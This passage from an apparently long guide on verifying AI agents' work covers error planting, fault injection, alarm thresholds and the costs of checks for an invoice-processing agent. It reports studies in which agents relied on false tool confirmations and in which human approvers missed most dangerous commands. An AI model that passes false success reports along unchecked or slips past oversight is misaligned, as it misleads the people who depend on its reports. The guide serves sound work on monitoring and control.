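which means that *q* must be greater than (*v* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and each false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 20 minutes. If catching the error saves eight hours, the alarm is worth showing when it has more than a 6% chance of being real. If catching the error saves only 30 minutes, the chance has to be above 60%. A company should therefore set a lower threshold for a payment to the wrong account than for a misspelled name.

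The damage from false alarms is hard to estimate, but ignoring it can lead to choosing the wrong check. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs contain errors. A loose check that catches 90% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 76 alarms, 27 of them real. A strict check that catches 80% with a 0.5% rate raises about 29, 24 of them real. If reviewers act on every real alarm from the strict check but overlook more than one in nine of the real alarms from the loose one, the strict check leads to more corrections. In Anthropic's experiment, people overlooked about six in seven dangerous commands.

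### Retiring checks that nobody acts on

Google's code-review tool has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons beside each warning. When the ratio of "Not useful" clicks to "Please fix" clicks for a check exceeds 10%, the team disables the check until its authors improve it. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, describes a similar measure called the fix rate, the share of warnings that lead to a code change. A rule that developers often ignore may raise too many false alarms, or its warnings may be correct but impossible to act on.

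Before a company retires a check, someone should read a sample of the ignored alarms. If the alarms are right but confusing, as with Google's formatting check, the company should change the message. A check for a rare but serious error may raise only two alarms a year, which is too few to judge the check by how people respond. When a company retires a check, it can keep logging the alarms without showing them to anyone.

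### Checking what the filters suppress

Suppressing alarms can make errors silent again. In the personal-assistant system described earlier, a filter for quiet hours blocked the alerts about a nine-hour outage. But an error is also effectively silent when people ignore its alarm. The company can limit the risk of suppression by logging every suppressed alarm with the reason and having a person review a random sample.

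In the two-stage example, the second check suppresses about 80 alarms a month, and about three of them are real. Reviewing 20 of the 80 each month would take a little over three hours at 10 minutes each and find about three errors every four months. The company could use each error to see what the second check gets wrong and adjust it.

One clean sample is only weak evidence that few errors are being suppressed. If all 20 items are correct, the error rate among suppressed alarms could plausibly be as high as 14%, or about 11 errors a month. After six clean months, the upper limit falls to about 2.5%, or two errors a month. The company can also review every suppressed alarm above a certain amount, since a random sample could easily miss a single large payment.

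The sample should stay out of the daily queue, because adding 20 mostly correct invoices to the 29 alarms would reduce the queue's precision from 87% to a little over 50%. Reviewing the sample in a separate weekly session avoids this, although reviewers who expect to find almost nothing may miss more errors.

The published tests of these systems provide little evidence about errors that nobody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues measured detection on bugs that people had already identified, and they acknowledge this limit. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it later.

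Random sampling is much less effective for invoices that the first check did not flag. There are about 890 of these a month, and only two contain an error. Reviewing 20 of them a month would find an error about once every two years.

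## Measuring detection by planting errors

To calculate a check's detection rate, a company needs errors that it knows about beforehand, and the simplest way to get them is to plant them. Sampling that turns up one missed error every two years is too slow. The alarm log contains only the errors that the check caught, and incident reports cover only those that someone eventually noticed.

### How to plant errors

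1. List the kinds of error that have caused past incidents and complaints.
2. Plant several errors of each kind, either in a copy of the system or in live items. Record each one in a file that the agent, the checks and the reviewers can't see.
3. Run the normal process.
4. Count how many errors of each kind raised an alarm, and how many someone then corrected.
5. Remove everything planted, and confirm that the ledger's totals have returned to their correct values.

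*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection in agent systems, uses the kind of record described in step 2. When its program injects a fault, it logs the fault's type and location in a separate "ground-truth record."

An error planted in a copy of the system can't cause a real payment, but the people who normally respond to alarms aren't involved. Planting errors in the live system tests those people too, but the harness then has to stop every planted payment before it reaches the bank. Anthropic ran a live test of this kind when it slipped dangerous commands into permission prompts.

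Where the company plants an error determines what the test measures. Changing a ledger entry after the agent has finished tests only the later checks, while changing a tool's response also tests whether the agent notices the error. The company should run the checks on unaltered items as well, because planted errors can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

### What the counts can show

Suppose a company plants 12 errors of each kind from the invoice example.

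| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | Real errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Invoice omitted or duplicated | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong supplier or account | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Payment reported but not made | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Unsupported statement | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 54 | 30 |

The checks caught 54 of 60 planted errors, or 90%. The 95% interval, the range of true detection rates reasonably consistent with this result, is about 80–95%. Halving the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. If the checks caught 216 of 240, the interval would be about 86–93%.

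A perfect score on 60 planted errors can't rule out a true miss rate of about 5%. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance of missing none of the errors is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰, which is still 5% when *m* is about 5%.

The figures for each kind of error are much less certain. The checks caught 8 of 12 wrong amounts, which is consistent with a detection rate from about 39% to 86%. They caught all 12 missing payments, but the miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

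The overall 90% detection rate also depends on how many errors of each kind the company planted. Among real errors, wrong amounts are the most common kind, and the checks are worst at catching them. Weighting each kind's detection rate by the number of real errors of that kind gives 86%, or about four missed errors a month instead of three.

### Breaking the system to test a check

A broken check that always passes looks the same as a working one with nothing to find. So after adding a check, Wu causes the violation it is meant to catch, confirms that the check reports it, and undoes the change. This exposed the 67 empty checks, as well as checks that searched the project for a phrase and found it in their own code.

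A check can also crash. The summary in Wu's system counted only checks that returned "fail," so it left out those that stopped with an error, and the audit reported that every rule held. A designer should therefore also crash a check on purpose and see whether anyone is alerted.

Wu later ran 16 destructive scenarios, ten that repeated known incidents and six that targeted suspected gaps. The system caught all 16, but only after Wu had added checks for gaps that the scenarios revealed. The result shows that the repairs worked, but it would be a poor estimate of how often the system catches new errors.

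For a fixed rule, such as matching the bank account on an invoice with the supplier's record, one or two planted violations are enough to show that the rule runs and that its alarm arrives. A language model or a person may catch an error one day and miss it the next, so measuring their detection rate takes dozens of planted errors. Repeating the test after each software or model change takes little work once a script can plant and remove the errors.

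### Planting faults in tool responses

Fault injection means making a component fail on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) injected one fault per run into 24 simulated tasks, such as trading and travel booking. The study covered six models and 1,920 runs. A language model judged, without being given the fault locations, whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem.

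| What the tool returned | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout error | 91.6% |
| Error that the tool is unavailable | 91.2% |
| Error that a parameter's name is wrong | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

In the last row, agents reported problems in about a quarter of runs in which the call had worked. If the same share of the runs with a wrong value, shown in the row above, would have produced a report anyway, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the rest. Detection rates also depend heavily on what counts as detection. Zhang and colleagues found lower rates for plausible wrong values, but they counted only agents that also tried to fix the problem.

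Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to check every result, using two versions of one model. Detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

Kraishan took two precautions that other tests also need. In more than a quarter of the runs meant to include an unavailable tool or a renamed parameter, the agent never called the affected tool, so no fault occurred. Kraishan excluded these runs because counting them as misses would have made detection look worse. Kraishan also ran each task twice without a fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Without this baseline, harmless variation between runs would have looked like damage from the faults. Only the unavailable tool clearly lowered the match rate below the baseline, to 40%.

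*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap between visible and plausible faults. In tests of five agent setups, agents passed about nine in ten trials with tool-execution faults and about half of those with data-quality faults. Passing a trial isn't the same as noticing the fault, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Kraishan's.

When a test injects faults at random, long tasks are more likely than short ones to contain a fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sets a fault probability for each tool step. At 10% per step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault, compared with 19% for a two-step task. The company should therefore count results per fault as well as per task.

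### Did the agent see the evidence?

An agent can miss a planted error because it ignored contrary evidence or because it never saw any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated these two cases in simulated airline and retail tasks. It recorded whether the agent relied on the false information, either by acting on it or by repeating it as fact.

| Planted fault | Runs in which the agent relied on it |
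|---|---|
| A flight's return date moved earlier | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong option listed for an ordered item | 47 of 58 |
| A booking change that never happened, reported as successful | 101 of 141 |
| The wrong type of payment method | 89 of 150 |

In the 149 runs with a wrong return date, the agent already had evidence of the error, because the same response showed an outbound flight that didn't fit the new date. The agent relied on a false booking confirmation in 101 runs. It had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of them, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in the other 57.

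He and colleagues then removed a cue that led agents to read the reservation again. Runs with a read-back fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and runs that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. For this fault, a designer would probably gain more from an automatic read-back than from a more skeptical model. But a read-back can fail if the agent interprets the result. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the evidence first, it still endorsed the false confirmation in the end.

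### Planted threats in airport security

Airports have planted errors in live work for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports typically plant threat images in 1–4% of bag scans. The study covers 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure detection of real ones.

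Comparing individual screeners took about 100 images each to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. The images also had to be hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average. The formula Buser and colleagues use gives roughly 170 images for a reliability of 0.8. A company that planted errors in 2% of its 1,000 monthly invoices would need five months to collect 100 results, even if one person reviewed them all.

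Planted errors may also make people more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets with feedback raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, detection didn't improve for a letter that was never planted. If the same is true of invoices, planting only wrong amounts won't help reviewers notice wrong accounts. The benefit in live work may be smaller, because the planted targets appeared in a quarter of the trials when they were used, far more often than in airport screening.

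The results can also show when reviewers get tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for aviation security, describes a study of planted images in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload.

### When planted errors are too easy to spot

The main weakness of the method is that planted errors can look different from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario. Some threats seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no attacker would hide them.

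In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners found threats more easily when the threats were badly aligned with the other items. Without that flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect can be much larger elsewhere, as it was for the oddly precise figures that Panda planted in company accounts.

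Round amounts, a supplier called "Test" or identical timestamps can make planted invoice errors stand out. To avoid this, a company can alter real invoices to include mistakes the agent has made before. It can also show a colleague a mix of planted and ordinary entries without the invoices. If the colleague can tell them apart, the planted entries need to be more realistic.

Replaying real incidents avoids most of this artificiality. The team feeds the original scan or tool response back into a copy of the system and sees whether an alarm goes off. But the team has usually added a check for each known incident, so replays tend to overstate the detection rate. Incidents that occurred after the checks were finished make a fairer test. Replays also can't include kinds of errors that nobody has noticed yet.

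### Auditing items that raised no alarm

Finding unknown kinds of error requires checking work that seems fine. Suppose the checks raise 32 alarms in a month, 27 of them real, and 968 items pass without an alarm. An auditor picks 200 of those 968 at random, compares them with the original invoices and bank records, and finds two errors. At that 1% rate, the checks missed about 10 errors, so they caught 27 of roughly 37, or 73%.

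This estimate is very rough. The true error rate among the silent items could be from about 0.3% to 3.6%, which means between 3 and 35 missed errors and a detection rate between 44% and 91%. At five minutes an item, the audit would also take almost 17 hours. Planting 60 errors gives a narrower range for less work, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If audits keep finding more errors than the planted-error test predicts, the planted errors were probably too easy or left out a common kind.

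Auditors miss errors too. The company can estimate how many by mixing ten planted errors into the sample. If the auditor finds eight of the planted errors and two real ones, this suggests that the sample contained two or three real errors.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the number of errors without planting any. Two reviewers independently check the same items. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If the 15 errors that the second reviewer found are half of the total, there are about 30:

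total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about five remain. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The method assumes that a reviewer is no more likely to find an error the other reviewer found than one the other missed. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to find than others. Suppose there are 40 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones but only a 10% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 20 errors, with about 16 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which suggests that almost none remain, when about 16 do.

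The estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer could see, such as a wrong price in a purchase order they both rely on. Two language models are a risky pair because they often make the same mistakes, so they may miss the same errors. Giving the reviewers different evidence, such as the scan for one and the supplier's statement for the other, reduces the overlap in what they miss. Both still have to look for the same kinds of error, because if one checks only amounts and the other only expense accounts, their lists have nothing in common and the formula divides by zero.

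## Choosing a set of checks and working out what it costs

Once a company has measured what its checks catch, it can work out whether another check is worth paying for. A new check is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of running it and handling its false alarms:

*N* × *p* × Δ*d* × *L* > *C* + *N*(1 − *p*) × Δ*f* × *w*

*N* is the number of items a month, and *p* is the error rate. The added detection, Δ*d*, is the share of all errors that the new check catches and the existing checks miss. *L* is how much more an error costs if nobody notices it than if someone corrects it. Δ*f* is the added false-alarm rate.

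The running cost, *C*, covers building the check (spread over the months it will be in use), upkeep, tokens, staff time and any delay while the agent waits for a result. The cost of a false alarm, *w*, covers the reviewer's time and the delay to correct work, such as a late payment.

Manufacturers have long used a simpler rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, which is to inspect every item if the share of defective items exceeds the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If these costs are $1 and $200, the break-even point is 0.5%. The formula above gives the same answer for a check that catches everything and raises no false alarms. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the logic unimpeachable but notes that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to assess because it is mostly damage to the company's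 reputation. Papadakis points out that the rule also assumes a stable process. An agent may not be stable, because a model update can suddenly change its error rate.

### How much a second check adds

A second check helps only with errors that the first one missed, so you can't add their detection rates. If the first check catches 80% of errors and the second catches a share *s* of the remaining 20%, together they catch 0.8 + 0.2*s*. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors therefore catch 96% together. If the second check catches only 30% of the first one's misses, the total is 86%.

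Two of Dubey's telemetry monitors show how much checks can overlap. On 1,002 runs with an injected fault, one monitor caught 645 failures and the other caught 429. If they had been independent, the weaker monitor would have caught about 153 of the 357 failures the stronger one missed, but it caught only 57.

Using two different methods can work better than using either one twice. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analyzed an experiment with two railway-signaling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by checking the code, and 36 by testing the program. The table shows the results for one program, calculated from how often students missed each fault.

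| Two rounds of work | Faults missed | Expected if the rounds were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the code twice | 25% | 19% |
| Testing twice | 33% | 24% |
| Checking once and testing once | 18% | 22% |

Repeating a method does worse than it would if misses were independent, because some faults are hard to find with that method. On one program, combining the methods did better than it would have if their misses were independent, because they had different weaknesses. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the code checkers missed. On the other program, the combination did slightly worse than it would have under independence but still beat repeating either method.

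A check's value can also change over time. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a cheap check that becomes unreliable when a tool it depends on degrades. Its rule for moving to a stronger check also compares the extra cost of that check with the extra loss it prevents. As the tool becomes more likely to be faulty, the best choice can switch from the cheap check to an independent one, or to no check if the independent one costs too much. The evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, not from working agent systems.

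### The invoice example, completed

The next table lists five checks for the 1,000 invoices. Assertions and supplier statements catch the same errors as in the earlier examples, except that the bank read-back now covers the missing payments. All the costs and false alarm figures are assumptions. Each false alarm costs $15, which is 10 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour plus $5 for the work held up.

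| | Errors a month | Bank read-back | Assertions | Report links | Supplier statements | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Invoice omitted or duplicated | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong supplier or account | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Payment reported but not made | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported statement | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total caught | 30 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 19 | 7 |
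| Running cost (assumed) | | $60 | $90 | $45 | $420 | $110 |
| False alarms (assumed) | | 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Total monthly cost | | $90 | $240 | $75 | $600 | $560 |

Collecting and matching the supplier statements takes six hours of staff time, which is most of their running cost. The second model costs 5 cents an invoice to read the scan and suggest an account, and the rest of its running cost is upkeep. We assume it catches two of the four wrong suppliers and one of the three wrong expense accounts.

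Suppose the company has a budget of $500 a month and loses $200 for each missed error. The best set it can afford is the bank read-back, the assertions and the report links, which together cost $405. They catch 19 errors and raise 14 false alarms. The other 11 errors (eight wrong amounts and three wrong expense accounts) go unnoticed, so the residual error rate is 1.1%.

The supplier statements reveal every error the assertions catch, plus eight more wrong amounts. Replacing the assertions with the statements would cost another $360 a month and prevent $1,600 in losses, so the $500 budget is too small if the $200 estimate is right. This assumes the statements arrive before the payments go out. If the statements arrive later, the assertions are still useful because they can stop a wrong payment.

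The table below shows the total monthly cost, including missed errors, for different losses per error. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

| Checks | Cost of checks | Alarms (false) | Errors left | $20 an error | $30 an error | $200 an error | $1,000 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | 30 | $600 | $900 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| Bank | $90 | 7 (2) | 25 | **$590** | $840 | $5,090 | $25,090 |
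| Bank, assertions, links | $405 | 33 (14) | 11 | $625 | **$735** | $2,605 | $11,405 |
| Bank, links, statements | $765 | 43 (16) | 3 | $825 | $855 | **$1,365** | $3,765 |
| Bank, links, statements, second model | $1,325 | 74 (46) | 2 | $1,365 | $1,385 | $1,725 | **$3,325** |

The statements become the better choice when a missed error costs more than $45. The second model catches seven errors for $560, so on its own it would be worthwhile if a missed error costs more than $80. If the statements are already in use, it catches only one more error, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than $560. Adding it would also lower the precision of the alarms from 63% to 38%, which could make reviewers less careful.

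These results depend on the checks catching every error listed for them in the table. If the statements revealed only six of the nine wrong amounts, six errors would remain instead of three, and the statements would be a better choice than the assertions only if each error cost more than $72. A company should also use a separate loss for each kind of error if it can, because a payment to the wrong supplier usually costs more than an unsupported sentence.

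### What verification adds to an agent's cost

Checks that use language models vary widely in cost. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured several methods, such as having a model criticize its own answer or two models debate. A single check multiplied delay by up to 28.9 and cost by up to 53.2. More expensive checks weren't always more accurate, and some made the results worse.

Checking every action can also use many more tokens for little benefit. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents a planner and a verifier that reviewed each action before it ran. The agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, but their task success rate barely changed. In one setup, runs averaged 130,000 tokens, but 5% used at least 355,000. The planner accounts for some of the increase, and the study used only two fairly small models.

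Checking selected steps is much cheaper. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to score a coding agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one. The table compares this method with others on SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Relative cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 1.00 | 75.5% |
| Small model, about 3% of steps | 1.09 | 77.2% |
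| Small model, every step | 2.26 | 76.4% |
| Agent's own model, every step | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Best of three complete runs, chosen by the agent's own model | 3.50 | 75.9% |

The success rates have margins of about one percentage point, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The costs also exclude the small model because it runs locally. In a preliminary test, checking only the steps where the agent was finishing its work cost 1.29 times the baseline, and the agent solved 76.6% of tasks. Checking every step raised the cost to 2.32 times the baseline, and the agent solved 76.0%.

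Narrow checks can add little delay. *AgentLoop* (2026) reports that its verification step took 130 to 317 milliseconds per request, at most 3.6% of the total time. Some checks save tokens by preventing wasted work. In *VeriTrace* (2026), adding an inspector to an agent that debugs hardware designs reduced total token use by about 18%, although the agent made more model calls and took longer.

The number of model calls needed to correct an error depends on what information the agent gets from the alarm. In Dubey's repair test, plain retries took 14.7 calls for each run they fixed, while telling the agent which check had failed reduced that to 6.4.

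A company can reduce delay by running a check in the background while the agent continues. If the check fails, the system discards the later work and returns to the last verified step. In tests by Ro and colleagues, this method shortened the time to a fully verified result by an average of 22–49% on three benchmarks. It only works for steps the system can undo.

### Removing one check at a time

A company can find out what each check contributes by turning it off and repeating the test with planted errors. *Veritas* (2026) similarly tested a system that builds verifiers for agent tasks without each of its parts. The table shows how the system's agreement score changed.

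| Part removed | Customer-service tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Description of the evidence the verifier will receive | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Rules that the task doesn't state | 0.472 | 0.741 |
| Part that turns this information into verdicts | 0.250 | 0.709 |

The unstated rules mattered a lot for customer service but not at all for coding, so a check may be more useful for one kind of work than another. Without the description of the evidence, the number of coding solutions with no verdict rose from 15 to 46, which accounts for most of the drop in the coding column.

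In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), a check on whether actions were physically possible raised task success by 2–7%, and a check that removed unhelpful messages raised it by up to 9%. Adding these gains together could overstate the combined benefit, because both checks may help with the same tasks.

### Kinds of check side by side

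The next table brings together measurements from earlier sections. "No figure" marks a gap in the evidence.

| Kind of check | Measured gain | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error instead of a plausible wrong value (Zhang and colleagues) | Task success rose by about 21 points | No figure | No figure |
| Reading the state before a retry (Mansoor and colleagues, invoices, high faults) | Runs with duplicates fell from 76% to 20% | No figure | No figure |
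| Agent that inspects the result (VAGEN) | Caught about 89–95% of failures | 5–10% of correct runs | 15–17 steps a task |
| Accounting rules in code (Panda) | Caught 53% of altered figures | None | No figure |
| Recalculated total and required calls (Dubey, later runs) | Caught 93% of failures | 0 of 64 correct runs | No figure |
| Rules on tool calls (AgentSpec, risky code) | Flagged about 91% of risky programs | 17% of alarms | 1–3 milliseconds |
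| Stronger tests (Yu, Cao and colleagues) | Rejected 15–20% of accepted patches | Tests for 53 of 500 tasks needed correction | About $5 a task |
| Model that judges the transcript (Advani) | Caught 13% of false successes | 8% of correct runs | About 4 seconds a run |
| Text classifier (Advani) | Caught 72% of false successes | 5% of correct runs | About 1 millisecond a run |
| Model that compares claims with sources (Wu, Wu and colleagues) | No figure | 5 of 110 alarms | No figure |
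| Person who approves each command (Anthropic) | Rejected 14% of dangerous commands | No figure | No figure |

The studies used different tasks and definitions of an error, so readers can't use the table to rank the checks. Only five of the eleven rows have a figure in every column, and none of the costs includes the time people spend on false alarms. In the invoice example, false alarms account for more than half the cost of the bank read-back, assertions and report links.

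### What a small team should add first

No study has compared different orders of adoption. Based on the costs in the invoice example and the evidence above, a reasonable order is:

1. Preserve error messages, and have the harness report work as done, not done or not verified.
2. Read back the result of every important action with ordinary code.
3. Add assertions for mistakes that have already happened, along with a check that each tool result has a form the tool can return. Dubey's version of this check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context.
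4. Compare counts and totals with an outside source, and require links for claims in reports.
5. Plant about a dozen errors of each kind to see which ones still get through.
6. Add a model-based check for those errors if it passes the cost rule.

Ro and colleagues injected faults into more than 100 workflows and found that errors in the last step did the most damage to the final result, followed by errors in the first step. Among the steps in between, those that combined the most inputs were the most vulnerable. If the team can check only a few of the invoice agent's steps, these results suggest checking the payments and the monthly report first, then the reading of the invoices.

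### Work that can't be undone

For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, the important checks have to come before the action:

1. Prepare a draft that someone can still cancel.
2. Confirm the critical facts with an independent source, such as the supplier's known phone number for a change of bank account.
3. Hold the action if any required fact is unknown.
4. Show a person the exact values when the possible loss is above a set limit.
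5. Read back the result, so that recovery can start quickly if something still goes wrong.

The limit in the fourth step depends on how reliable the automatic check is. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can act on stored information, run a check first, or decline to act. The check isn't worth running when the possible loss is small. It also isn't worth running when the loss is very large, because even a passed check leaves too much risk to act.

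Suppose a supplier's stored account number has a 3% chance of being wrong. An automatic check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the number is right or wrong. Holding the payment for a person to review costs $20, and we assume the person always decides correctly. If the automatic check passes, the chance that the number is wrong falls to about 0.34%. The table shows the cheapest choice for different losses.

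| Loss if the money goes to the wrong account | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about $130 | Pay without checking |
| About $130 to $5,500 | Run the check, and hold the payment if it fails |
| Above about $5,500 | Hold the payment for a person without running the check |

If the check were right 99% of the time at the same price, the upper limit would rise to about $61,000. A company that makes many large payments could therefore save a lot of staff time by paying for a more reliable check.
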